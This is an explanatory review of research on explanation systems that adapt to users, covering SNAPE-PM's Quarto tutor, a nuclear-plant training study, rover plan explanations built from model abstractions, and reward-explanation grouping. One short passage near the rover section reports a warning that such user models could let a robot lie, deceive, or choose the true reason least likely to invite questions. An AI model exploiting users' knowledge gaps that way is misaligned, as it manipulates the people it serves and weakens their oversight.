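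The broadband help system learned its strategy from simulated users before real people used it, and it tracked only which terms users knew. SNAPE-PM makes a new plan before each message, and its user model also covers attention and mental workload.

### How the program represents the game and the learner

SNAPE-PM stores the game as a network of small facts, each linking two things, such as "Quarto has strategy". It groups related facts into blocks and explains one block at a time. Every fact has a complexity from 1 to 3 and a list of other facts that make it easier to understand. SNAPE-PM also keeps a current estimate of how well the learner has grasped each fact, called the fact's level of understanding.

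These levels mostly determine what the program explains next. How it words the explanation depends on four broader estimates about the learner.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in board games | Happy smileys | Experts get more comparisons with other games and more extra detail |
| Cognitive load (mental workload) | Slower typing and more deletions than usual for this person; low expertise | A learner under high load gets fewer facts at once |
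| Attentiveness | Any smiley, happy or unhappy | Inattentive learners get fewer examples and comparisons |
| Cooperativeness | Typed questions | Silence from a cooperative learner counts more towards understanding |

The program updates these estimates with a dynamic Bayesian network. For each estimate, the network stores the probabilities that the true value is low, medium or high. It starts from the previous probabilities and adjusts them based on what the learner has just done. For example, attentive people react more often, so a click makes high attentiveness more probable. The earlier probabilities still count, so one click doesn't determine the estimate.

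### From an unhappy smiley to the next message

Suppose the program has just written that the opponent picks the learner's next piece, and the learner clicks the unhappy smiley. The program lowers the level of understanding for that fact, say to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The starting values in this example are invented, but the formulas come from Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp (2025), in *SNAPE-PM*, an earlier paper on the program.)

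The network then raises its estimate of attentiveness because the learner reacted, and slightly lowers its estimate of expertise because the reaction wasn't happy. When estimating expertise, it treats an unhappy click the same as silence, since an earlier study had found no link between negative reactions and how expert people said they were. The lower expertise estimate in turn raises the estimate of cognitive load. Suppose the estimates are now 0.4 for expertise and 0.8 for attentiveness.

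The learner hasn't asked a question, so the program can either introduce a new fact or go back over the old one. It treats this choice as a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible situations, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and the reward for each action. The process is "non-stationary" because the chances and rewards change as the program revises its picture of the learner. The program chooses using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible sequences of messages and looks for the ones with the best total reward. *SNAPE* (Robrecht and Kopp, 2023) had introduced this way of planning explanations with a simpler user model.

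All the rewards here are zero or negative. The program loses 1 point for going back over the misunderstood fact immediately, and more for returning to it later, because jumping between topics carries a penalty. For introducing a new fact, it loses 1 minus the average level of understanding of the facts the new one builds on. If the next fact builds only on the misunderstood one, the program loses 0.7 points by introducing it now. If it first clears up the misunderstanding and raises the level to 0.75, it loses only 0.25 on the new fact. That makes a total loss of 1.25 points, compared with 2.7 for moving on and coming back from a neighbouring fact. Unless the learner asks about something else, the program also can't leave the block until it counts every fact in it as understood, so it should go back straight away.

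It has four ways to do so. It can rephrase the fact, give an example, add a detail, or compare Quarto with another game. Here *U* is the current level of understanding, *U′* the expected new level, *E* the learner's expertise and *c* the complexity of the fact:

rephrasing or example: U′ = U + (1 − U)/2 + 0.5E/c

added detail or comparison: U′ = U + (1 − U)/2 + E²/c

For a fact of complexity 2, rephrasing would raise this learner's level from 0.3 to 0.75, and an added detail would raise it to 0.73. With an expertise of 0.8, the level would reach 0.85 after rephrasing and 0.97 after the added detail, so an expert would do better with the detail.

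The program also estimates the chance that the learner will take the message in. If the learner's attentiveness is *A*, the estimate is (1 + *A*)/2 for a rephrasing or a detail, and *A* for an example or a comparison. Here the values are 0.9 and 0.8. Rephrasing is the best option on both counts, so the next message would probably be the program's stock rewording, "It is not you who picks the piece for you, it is your opponent."

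Under these formulas, an example can never do better than a rephrasing, because both add the same amount of understanding and the example is more likely to fail. That seems wrong for a learner who has understood the words but can't picture the move. The designers based some of their assumptions on recorded explanations between people, but set values such as the 0.5 by hand.

The program adjusts how much it presents at once to the learner's cognitive load. It multiplies 1 minus the load by 5 to get the amount of complexity the learner can handle. At a load of 0.6, the result is 2, which is enough for two simple facts or one of medium difficulty.

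Robrecht and colleagues first tested SNAPE-PM on simulated learners. One, called "Hermione", reacted to 90% of messages, mostly positively, and her explanation took 135 turns on average. Another, called "Neville", reacted to 80%, mostly negatively, and his took 482 turns, which would last at least 40 minutes at the pace the researchers later used with real people. The simulated learners reacted at random according to fixed probabilities and couldn't learn anything, so these tests show that the program responds to feedback, but not whether its responses help.

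They also exposed a weakness in the user model. Another simulated learner, "Luna", changed her behaviour every 30 turns. When she became knowledgeable but stayed inattentive, the estimate of her expertise rose very slowly because she seldom clicked anything. A quiet expert would presumably keep getting explanations meant for a novice. The model could also overestimate a novice who clicks the happy smiley out of politeness, like the broadband users who might say "OK" after plugging in the wrong cable.

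### What 199 people learned

Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues preregistered their main test and recruited 199 people online in German-speaking countries. Each person received one of three versions of the explanation. The fixed version stated every fact once and accepted no reactions or questions. The knowledge-only version accepted both but used them only to update the levels of understanding, keeping the four broader estimates at preset values. The fully adaptive version updated those four estimates as well.

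Participants then judged 32 statements about Quarto. Some tested simple knowledge of the game, and others required them to choose a move in a game situation. The researchers used the answers to calculate separate scores for general and deep understanding. The table gives each adaptive version's advantage over the fixed one in standard deviations, estimated here from the published test statistics, assuming about 66 people per group.

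| | Fixed | Knowledge-only | Fully adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 80 | 147.4 | 146.2 |
| Advantage in general understanding | – | 0.32 (p = 0.194) | 0.46 (p = 0.028) |
| Advantage in deep understanding | – | 0.31 (p = 0.238) | 0.44 (p = 0.036) |

Only the fully adaptive version did significantly better than the fixed one. Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues conclude that tracking expertise, load, attentiveness and cooperativeness can improve an explanation. To show this, the fully adaptive version would have to do better than the knowledge-only version, but the two did not differ significantly. The estimated gap between them is about 0.13 standard deviations, and if that is the true size, a study would need roughly 900 people per version to detect it reliably.

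The preset values make the versions harder to compare. The knowledge-only version fixed everyone's expertise at 0.75, and the formulas in the 2025 paper favor introducing a fact through a comparison once expertise passes 0.5. So the knowledge-only version probably explained Quarto by comparing it to chess, even to people who had never played chess. Part of any advantage of the full version may come from avoiding that mistake, which a lower preset might also have avoided.

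Participants also rated the explanation on 13 questions. Overall ratings, satisfaction and how well people thought they had understood did not differ between versions, although their test scores did.

People rated both adaptive versions higher for control and for adapting to them, which is unsurprising because the fixed version had nothing for them to click. They found the fixed version more consistent (p < 0.001 against each of the others). They also rated it more relevant and better structured than the fully adaptive version, but those differences (p = 0.03 and 0.046) are weak evidence because the researchers ran so many tests.

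The lower consistency may be partly because the program sometimes interpreted a question correctly but then explained something else. It did this when the answer was complex and the learner had not yet grasped the facts behind it. A human teacher might do the same, but would say "I'll come to that in a moment." TRR 318's *Project A01*, the research project behind SNAPE-PM, is now studying such remarks about the conversation itself.

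### Was the adaptive explanation more efficient?

Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues write that the full user model lets the program shorten the explanation while still improving understanding. They say a program with this model is more effective and efficient than, for example, one that adapts only to the learner's knowledge.

The turn counts don't support this. The fully adaptive version took 1.2 fewer turns than the knowledge-only version, less than 1%, while the length of individual explanations varied widely (the standard deviations were 49 and 37 turns). The fully adaptive version combined several facts in one message more often, in 6.47% of turns against 5.68% (p = 0.030), or about one extra combined message per explanation.

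The fully adaptive version took 83% more turns than the fixed one. Each message stayed on the screen for five to eight seconds, so the fixed explanation lasted about 7 to 11 minutes and the adaptive one about 12 to 19, not counting pauses for typing. The adaptive version improved understanding by a little under half a standard deviation. That improvement may be worth the extra time, but it does not make the adaptive version more efficient.

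The researchers see the greater length and variety of the adaptive explanations as a possible sign of successful adaptation, because different people need different amounts of explanation. They acknowledge that both adaptive versions tended to estimate understanding cautiously. A program that underestimates what someone has understood will tell them more than they need, and turn counts don't show whether repetition was useful.

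Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on why someone wants the explanation. Someone who wants to start a game tonight can pick up the finer points while playing, but someone who must operate equipment correctly the first time should probably accept another ten minutes of explanation. The group had reached a similar view in an earlier experiment, also on explaining a game. In *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (2023), Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp concluded that whether to adapt depends on the goal of the explanation, the complexity of the subject and outside constraints.

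### Separating adaptation from interaction

Unlike users of the adaptive versions, users of the fixed version couldn't ask questions or show that they were confused, and they read each fact only once. The benefit of the fully adaptive version could therefore have come from the chance to take part, from repetition, or from spending longer on the rules, rather than from adaptation. Showing people the fixed explanation twice would have taken 160 turns and made a useful comparison.

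The 2023 experiment came closer to separating these causes. It compared a non-interactive explanation, an interactive one that did not adapt, and one that was both interactive and adaptive. In a later summary, Robrecht-Hilbig and colleagues call the second version "statically adaptive". They report that both interactive versions improved general understanding, but only the adaptive one significantly improved deep understanding. If so, letting people respond was enough for the basics, and adaptation may have helped with the harder material.

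Interaction can help even without a user model. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, taught people how a computer model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the explanations. The other group got the same kinds of explanation by choosing questions from a list. This second group then predicted the model's answers better (p = 0.004), although they didn't feel they understood it better. The researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 people recruited, after excluding those who were inattentive, rushed or didn't finish. Still, a list of questions is far easier to build than a Bayesian network, so tutor designers should probably try it first.

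### Learning to run a power plant

Another way to isolate adaptation is to let everyone ask questions and change only the answers. Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) did this in *Let people fail!* with a simulated nuclear power plant. Learners had 30 minutes to work out its goals and rules by operating it. Twenty-two people had help from a talking computer program, 22 had help from iCub, a child-like humanoid robot, and 11 worked alone.

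At each step, the learner selected an action and could then ask what the agent would do, and why. The agent chose its actions with a decision tree that tested readings such as pressure and water level. To answer a "why" question, it gave the result of one of these tests, for example that the water level was at or below 25.

For half of the people with each agent, the agent based its reason on the most important test it had not yet mentioned. The other half received a contrastive explanation, which explains why the agent chose its action rather than the one the person expected. To find it, the agent looked for the test that separated its choice from the learner's. If the learner wanted to move the fuel rods and the agent chose to add water, the agent would give the reading that decided between the two. The user model contained only what the learner was about to do.

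The two kinds of explanation led to similar scores on a final test of the plant's goals and rules, though with only about 11 people per combination of agent and explanation, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People using the computer decided faster with contrastive explanations and so took more actions, but people with the robot did not speed up. After contrastive explanations, people with the robot dropped their own choice and followed the agent's about 65% of the time, compared with 47% for people using the computer (p = 0.038).

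Matarese and colleagues attribute this to the robot being more persuasive. But the computer group was in Germany and the robot group in Italy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The agent's advice was good, so following it did no harm to the plant, but a tailored reason could be just as persuasive when the advice is bad.

The people who taught themselves did best on the final test, scoring significantly higher than three of the four groups with an agent. They also damaged the plant more often while practising. Matarese and colleagues suggest that they explored more freely, while the others tended to follow the agent without thinking much about its advice. Time may also have contributed, since everyone had the same half-hour and those with an agent spent some of it listening to answers. When the researchers later asked people to run the plant as well as they could without causing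 damage, the self-taught group performed no differently from the others.

Eleven people are too few to show that explanations hinder learning, but the result is a reason to test a tutor against practice as well as against other tutors. Participants in the Quarto study read about the game without playing it, and a few practice moves might have taught them more than some of the 66 extra turns.

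## A planning robot that explains at the user's level of detail

In the power plant experiment, the agent explained one action at a time, so it only had to find the reading that explained why its choice differed from the learner's. A whole plan is harder to explain. If an operator thinks a robot's detour is pointless, the operator may not know about an obstacle, a low battery or a mission rule, and the robot can't tell which of these the operator is missing.

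*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) proposes a way for a robot to explain its plan without knowing exactly what the operator knows. In the main example, a Mars rover plans to return to base before driving to a point where it can observe a sandstorm, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight there. The journal version, *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021), gives two true answers. The rover could say that it must first drop off its samples, or that its motors need recalibrating every 20 miles. An operator may find the first answer easier to understand, while an engineer may prefer the second.

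### Representing what the user doesn't know

The robot plans with a model of its task, made up of facts, actions, a starting state and a goal. Each action has requirements, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If *s* is the set of facts that are true now, then after an action

new state = (s ∪ facts the action makes true) \ facts the action makes false

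A plan works if every action's requirements hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

The 2021 method represents someone who knows less by deleting a fact everywhere it occurs, including from the requirements and effects of every action. The 2018 version instead made the effects of some actions uncertain. Deleting requirements makes actions possible in more situations, so the coarser model allows every plan that works in the full model and some that don't. For example, someone who doesn't know about the battery limit thinks the rover can do more than it can.

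Deleting different combinations of facts produces up to 2ⁿ models for *n* facts. Sreedharan and colleagues arrange these models in a lattice, a network in which each link adds or removes one fact, with the full model at the bottom and the coarsest at the top. They assume that the user holds one of these models but that the robot doesn't know which. The user's model is therefore an abstraction of the robot's, and an explanation restores some of the missing detail.

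### A blocked corridor and a low battery

In this invented example, which follows the rules of the 2021 paper, a rover at a depot has to photograph a storm from a lookout. The rover has four actions.

| Action | Requirements | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge | At the depot | Battery charged |
| Drive through the corridor | At the depot, corridor clear | At the lookout |
| Drive over the ridge | At the depot | At the lookout |
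| Photograph the storm | At the lookout, battery charged | Storm photographed |

At the start, the corridor is blocked and the battery is low. The rover plans to recharge, drive over the ridge and take the photograph. The operator may know about both problems, only one of them or neither, so there are four models the operator could have. The last two columns show whether two alternative plans would work in each model.

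| Model | Recharge, corridor, photograph | Corridor, photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | Fails | Fails |
| Corridor only | Fails | Fails |
| Battery only | Works | Fails |
| Neither fact | Works | Works |

The operator asks, "Why don't you recharge, go through the corridor and take the photograph?" This plan works in two of the models, so the operator must have one of those two in mind. Someone who proposes recharging probably knows about the battery, but they might have copied the step from the rover's own plan.

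The rover can answer without settling this. It starts from the coarsest model in which the operator's plan works, the one with neither fact, and adds facts back. The plan still works with the battery fact restored, because it includes a recharge, but fails at the second step with the corridor fact restored. The rover therefore answers that it can use the corridor only when the corridor is clear, and that the corridor is blocked now.

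That answer is also right for an operator who already knew about the battery, because a plan that fails in a coarse model also fails in every more detailed version of that model. Sreedharan and colleagues prove this. They also prove that the answer requiring the fewest changes to the coarsest candidate models requires the fewest changes to the actual user's model. A change might be a new requirement for an action.

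A user may propose several alternatives at once, and one fact may not refute them all. Finding the smallest set that does is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. The researchers therefore also offer a greedy search. At each step, it picks the fact with the lowest value of

cost of the fact ÷ number of remaining alternatives it rules out

The paper states that the result is within a factor of ln *k* of the best possible answer if no single fact rules out more than *k* alternatives. That can't be quite right, because the factor would be zero when *k* is 1. The standard bound for this kind of search is 1 + ln *k*.

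### Better questions get more detailed answers

In the 2021 paper's rover example, a novice suggests driving straight to a site and taking a rock sample. The rover answers that sampling needs the battery above 75%. When an engineer suggests the same trip with a stop to draw power from solar cells, the rover answers that the solar panels aren't active.

The engineer gets a more technical answer because the engineer asked a more technical question. Two people who propose the same plan get the same answer, whatever their training, unless the designer gave the robot a different lattice for each. Relying on the question avoids the mistakes of trusting job titles or self-ratings, but an expert who asks a hasty question gets an answer meant for a novice.

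Designers can also control the order in which facts come up. Sreedharan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with a real robot that put away groceries and needed a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. When a novice asked why it didn't finish the job alone, the explanation was simply that the shelf was out of reach. When an expert suggested a particular grip, the explanation was that gripping the jar low down would make the arm hit the table. The demonstration used two scripted questions, so it doesn't show that either person would have preferred the answer they got to the other one.

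### What a correct answer can leave out

Suppose the operator had asked a simpler question: "Why don't you just go through the corridor and take the photograph?" This plan works only in the model with neither fact, so the operator must be unaware of both. Either fact would refute the plan. The rover explains only the corridor fact, which is easier to explain because it concerns one action, while the battery fact concerns both recharging and taking photographs.

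The operator now accepts that the corridor is blocked. If she takes manual control and drives the rover over the ridge without recharging it, it will reach the lookout unable to take the photograph. Her question had shown that she didn't know about the battery, but the rover's explanation didn't mention it.

Most answers of this kind will leave something out. A plan fails if any requirement isn't met, so one fact is always enough to refute a single unworkable plan. Even if the plan has several problems, the minimal answer gives only one, which may not be the most dangerous.

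Sreedharan and colleagues see this brevity as an advantage because unnecessary details might overwhelm and confuse the person. That is reasonable for an onlooker who only wants to know why the rover took a detour, but an explanation that leaves out the battery tells a supervisor like this operator too little. She could ask "Why do you need to recharge?", and the 2021 paper outlines how to answer such questions, but she would first have to suspect that the recharge mattered.

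An older method called model reconciliation would do better here. It corrects the user's beliefs until the robot's plan looks like the best one. The rover would then have to mention the battery, because otherwise skipping the recharge would look quicker. But these explanations can be much longer, and the original method requires a model of the user's beliefs. Model reconciliation could also leave out a danger that doesn't affect which plan is best, such as loose rock that makes the lookout unsafe for anyone on foot.

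The proofs are also about the robot's model, which may not match the world. If someone has cleared the corridor since the rover last updated its map, the rover will give a wrong answer that follows from its model. The operator can't tell from the answer alone that it is wrong.

The basic method also assumes that the user is missing facts but has no false beliefs. The 2021 paper relaxes this assumption by starting from a model with no facts and explaining everything the robot's model contains about each fact it restores. This corrects any mistakes about those facts, but it may repeat a lot that the user already knows. The method still can't address a belief about something missing from the robot's model, such as a damaged wheel that the rover can't represent.

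Even someone who has the right facts may not be able to work out what follows from them. *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, by Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, addresses this by simplifying the model for users who can't reason as far as the system can.

A robot that estimates what its user doesn't know could also exploit those gaps. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the same models of users' beliefs can support lies and deception. The robot could also take advantage of the user without lying, by choosing, from several true reasons, the one least likely to prompt another question.

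### Tests on planning problems and on students

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on five standard planning problems, including one involving a rover and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They used 30 cases of each, in which the simulated user didn't know about up to half of the kinds of fact in the model. A program generated alternative plans that worked in one of the coarser models but not in the full one.

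When the user raised one alternative, the best answer necessarily used only one kind of fact. For the rover, this meant about 3.6 changes to the user's model on average, compared with 169 for explaining everything that might be missing. The saving was smaller for other problems. With four alternatives, the best answer needed 6% of all the possible changes for the rover, but 62% for Sokoban and 69% for a satellite problem.

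For the rover with four alternatives, the greedy search cut the average time from 204 seconds to 49 and made the answers about 5% more costly. Even 49 seconds is a long wait for a reply in conversation, though the computers used in the test are now years old.

The researchers also tested whether people find a coarser model easier to use. Twenty-eight students had five minutes to push a box to its target in a version of Sokoban where they first had to turn on a switch. Nobody told them what the actions required. Whenever they tried something impossible, half of the students saw the full state of the game and all the rules. The other half saw only the parts that concerned one unmet requirement, and the program added more facts if they failed again.

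Students with the shorter explanations took 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the others. They also reported a lower mental workload on the NASA-TLX (8.4 versus 10.1), mainly because they rated mental demand lower. Sreedharan and colleagues call the difference significant but report no statistical test, and with 14 students per group it could be due to chance.

The program in the experiment also picked one of the unmet requirements at random instead of using the lattice search, and it didn't estimate what each student knew at the start. The results support the claim that someone stuck on one rule is better off not being shown all the rules, but they don't show that matching the detail to the person helps, or that people given the smallest answer avoid the next mistake.

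### Predicting what else will surprise someone

If the rover could predict from one question what else the operator didn't know, it could mention the battery before she drove off. In *Not all users are the same*, Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021) tried this kind of prediction with a simulated rescue robot. As the robot carries a victim to safety, a supervisor marks each step as expected or unexpected.

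The experiment had five types of supervisor, each with two false beliefs. One type thought the robot shouldn't pick up a first-aid kit or cross a fence. Another thought that refuelling was unnecessary and that a puddle could break the robot.

The system first had to discover these types of user. Simulated observers received different sets of explanatory messages and marked which of the robot's steps they found unexpected. For each observer, the system estimated the smallest set of messages that would leave no step unexpected, then grouped observers who needed similar sets. To choose the number of groups, it counted how often members of the same group disagreed about a step after receiving the same messages, and stopped splitting groups when further splits no longer reduced disagreement much. It found the right types in three of four settings. In the fourth, it merged two types whose false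 beliefs were never relevant to the steps they saw.

When the robot meets a new supervisor, it updates the probability of each type after every round of marks:

new probability of a type ∝ old probability × chance that this type would give these marks

Suppose each of the five types starts with a probability of 20%. A supervisor then marks the robot's picking up the first-aid kit as unexpected. A supervisor of the first-aid type would do this 98% of the time, and one of any other type 2% of the time, so the probability of the first-aid type rises to about 92%. The robot can then explain, before it reaches a fence, that fences don't stop it. The broadband program did something similar when it described the Ethernet socket to someone who had asked about the Ethernet cable.

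The robot weighs the drawbacks of sending each message against those of leaving a step unexplained. Soni and colleagues point out that it could also learn the supervisor's type by withholding a message and seeing whether the supervisor gets confused. That could save time in training, but it seems unwise during a real rescue. The version they tested with people didn't plan ahead in this way.

In that test, 40 people each learned the beliefs of one type. Half received explanations for the type the robot inferred. The other half received enough explanation to satisfy all five types.

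| | Explained for all types | Explained for inferred type | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the robot | 120 s | 101 s | 0.04 |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

This is some of the clearest evidence so far against telling everyone everything. People who received the explanation for all types were confused by more steps, even though it should have left nothing unexpected. They had to find the corrections they needed among corrections of mistakes they hadn't made. In the laptop study, by contrast, the extra sentences explained the recommendation the person was reading.

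But the test suited the method unusually well. Soni and colleagues gave people the same false beliefs that the system had learned to detect, and checked that they remembered them. Real supervisors' beliefs wouldn't divide into five types with no overlap. Someone who fitted the first-aid type on the first step but also distrusted puddles might miss an explanation they needed. The quiz also covered only corrections relevant to each person's assigned type.

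### Learning how much detail a teammate wants

A teammate who lacks several related facts may not want to hear each one. In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) had a simulated robot guide someone out of an office building after an earthquake. The robot could say that the power was out, or explain particular consequences, such as a locked door or a lift that no longer worked. It started with the general explanation and added detail until the person could see why it had chosen its route.

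The researchers sorted 13 detailed changes into five groups, each with a general explanation. (A program can also form such groups automatically, as in work on the features of a robot's reward.) The robot learned which explanations to give through reinforcement learning guided by examples from people. It learned how people tend to want the information arranged, but the paper doesn't report separate preferences for each teammate.

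Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama compared this robot with two earlier methods, one that spread detailed explanations over the plan and one that gave them in an order designed to be easy to follow. They recruited 68 people online and kept 54 responses. The robot gave about 4 explanations per scenario, and the earlier methods gave about 9 each. People's answers agreed with the robot's plan 94% of the time, compared with 87% and 78% for the earlier methods, and they reported less mental demand.

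The researchers had also inserted random actions into the robot's behaviour to give people something to question, and three of its 36 actions were questionable. People questioned an average of 3.2 actions with the new method, 4.7 when the robot spread out its explanations and 7.2 when it gave them in the easy order. Shorter, grouped explanations may therefore reduce false alarms. But these averages don't show whether people questioned the three questionable actions, which is what matters for a supervisor. The paper also counts 51 of the study's 54 responses as matches for the new method, so it isn't clear how many people tried each alternative.

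The general explanations can still leave out too much. A user who hears "The power is out" would know not to rely on the lift, but might not guess that a door has locked as well.

### Explaining a whole policy or only the differences

An agent can also explain its behaviour in every situation at once. A complete explanation lists what the agent does in each situation, while a contrastive explanation lists only where the agent's behaviour differs from behaviour the user already knows. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested which type was easier to use.

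People saw a character at a point in a maze and predicted its next move from a decision tree. Every branch of a complete tree ended in a move, but some branches of a contrastive tree ended in "same as Alice", so people had to remember Alice's rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if blocked. Small trees had four or five endings and large ones had nine or ten. The policies were randomly generated stand-ins for an agent's learned policies.

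| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Seemed easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any row. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's rule in mind may have been extra work. They also write that complete explanations were no worse when they were larger, but a non-significant difference can't establish that. In that condition, people made 92% correct predictions with the small contrastive trees and 84% with the large complete ones. The researchers excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who can already read a decision tree.

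Unlike the participants in the experiment, the rover's operator compares the rover's plan with her own proposal, which she doesn't have to memorise, and she hears about one failure instead of a whole policy. The experiment is more relevant to a robot that tells a colleague "I'll do what the old robot did, except on the ridge", because the colleague must remember what the old robot did.

A complete explanation also covers situations nobody has asked about, a benefit the experiment didn't measure. If everything a supervisor needs fits into a tree with ten endings, the designer should probably show all of it. A rover with nearly 200 details to explain has to be more selective, but its answer about the corridor could still include any limit that would make a manual override fail, such as the low battery.

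## Grouping the features of a robot's reward to make it easier to understand

The rover simplified its explanations by removing facts from a model of its plan. Researchers have also tried grouping details together, using a robot's reward function, the rule that scores how good or bad each situation is. A robot that plans with this rule picks the actions that lead to the highest total reward, so someone who understands the rule can often predict what the robot will do in situations nobody has explained.

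Many reward functions are weighted sums:

R(s) = ω₁φ₁(s) + ω₂φ₂(s) + …

Here *s* is the state, the situation the robot is in. Each φ is a feature, a property of the state that the robot can measure, and each ω is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. Suppose a hospital delivery robot loses 1 point for every minute it takes and 4 points for every person it passes too closely. A minute in which it passes two people too closely scores −1 × 1 − 4 × 2 = −9.

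A robot whose reward has two features can state their weights, but a list of 30 would be hard to use. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) planned to compare six kinds of explanation. Three describe the features, by listing them all with their weights, listing only some, or combining several into one. The others show behaviour, such as the robot's best and worst routes or its choices in a few important states.

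*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people understood the reward less well and reported a higher workload as the number of features grew. Stating the reward directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but giving all or nearly all of the information also raised workload. Abstractions improved understanding more than any other method except direct statement, and were associated with lower workload and better ratings when there were many features.

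The researchers had made those abstractions by hand. In her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman adds that a good abstraction has to suit the subject, the situation and the user. Making a new one by hand for every user would be slow, so she and two colleagues looked for a way to generate them.

### Forming the groups automatically

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one thing while keeping what it reveals about another. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced it in 1999, as TU Berlin's *The Information Bottleneck* recounts. Applied to rewards, the method looks for the groups that

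maximise I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

*X* stands for the features of a state, *Y* for its reward, and *Z* for the group the explanation puts the state in. I(X;Z) is the complexity of the explanation, or how much someone learns about the state's features from being told its group. I(Y;Z) is its informativeness, or how much they learn about the reward. The number β sets how heavily complexity counts against an explanation.

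Both quantities are in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In general,

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), where H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the reward before someone hears the group, H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty left afterwards, and p(y) is the probability of each reward. I(X;Z) is defined the same way. If every state is in one group, complexity is zero and the explanation is useless. Sanneman and colleagues compare more complex groupings to a language that has the word "crimson" as well as "red".

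An invented example shows what β does. A cleaning robot is equally likely to be in any of four rooms. Each visit goes either well or badly, and the chance of a good visit is 100% in the hall, 90% in the lobby, 10% in the kitchen and 0% in the storeroom. The last three columns show the formula's value for three settings of β, and the row with the highest value in each column is chosen.

| Groups | I(X;Z) | I(Y;Z) | β = 0.02 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
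|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every room separate | 2 | 0.77 | **0.73** | −0.23 | −1.03 |
| Hall with lobby, kitchen with storeroom | 1 | 0.71 | 0.69 | **0.21** | −0.19 |
| All rooms together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

When β is small, the method keeps all four rooms separate. At 0.5, it merges the hall with the lobby, because telling them apart adds one bit of complexity across the building but only 0.05 bits of information about the reward. At 0.9, it puts all four rooms in one group, because even two groups would add more complexity than their information about the reward justifies.

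β works as a gradual control here because the rewards are uncertain. In the experiments, each state always had the same reward. If the groups follow the reward values, every bit about the state is then also a bit about the reward, so I(X;Z) equals I(Y;Z) and the formula becomes (1 − β) × I(Y;Z). Any β below 1 favours a separate group for every reward value, and any β above 1 favours a single group. To get something in between, a designer has to limit the complexity or the number of groups directly.

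### What people understood from the groups

In the first experiment, people saw a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1. On the "Manhattan" grid, one square had a reward of 1, and the rewards fell by 0.33 with each step away from it. On the random grid, neighbouring squares had unrelated rewards. The explanation was a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions and gave one value for each.

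Sanneman and colleagues measured how faithful each map was by its distortion, the average squared difference between the reward the map gives for a square and the square's real reward. More complex maps normally have less distortion, which would make the effects of complexity and distortion hard to separate. So the researchers also generated maps designed to predict something other than reward, such as a square's column. The column maps divide the grid into vertical strips, and they predict reward poorly however narrow the strips are.

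Three purposes and five levels of complexity gave 15 maps for each grid. Fifty-one people completed the survey, and the researchers analysed 45 of the responses. Each person saw one map for each kind of grid, so only about three people saw any particular map.

People answered the NASA-TLX workload questions and took two tests of understanding. In the feature-based test, they ranked the squares by importance. Their score was the number of pairwise comparisons (such as "square A is worth more than square B") found in both their ranking and the true one, divided by the number found in either. In the policy-based test, they chose the best path from one corner to the opposite one:

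score = 1 − (reward of best path − reward of chosen path) ÷ (reward of best path − reward of worst path)

The second experiment replaced squares with 122 colours. A colour's reward was either the amount of blue in it or, in a discontinuous version, a value that jumped up and down as the blue increased. For the policy-based test, people planned a path that collected coloured samples. Forty-seven people took part, and the analysis again covered 45.

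The table gives Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

| | Manhattan grid | Random grid | Colours, continuous | Colours, discontinuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and ranking score | −0.97 | −0.83 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| Distortion and path score | −0.63 | −0.68 | Weak, not significant | Weak, not significant |
| Complexity and workload | 0.23 (p = 0.13) | 0.53 | 0.24 (p = 0.06) | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

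Correlations given without a p-value are significant at p < 0.001, apart from those marked as weak. People ranked the squares and colours better when the map was more faithful. This is partly a result of the test's design, because the map stayed on the screen while people answered. Someone who read a misleading map perfectly would still give a misleading ranking. The experiments therefore don't show what people would remember about the robot an hour later.

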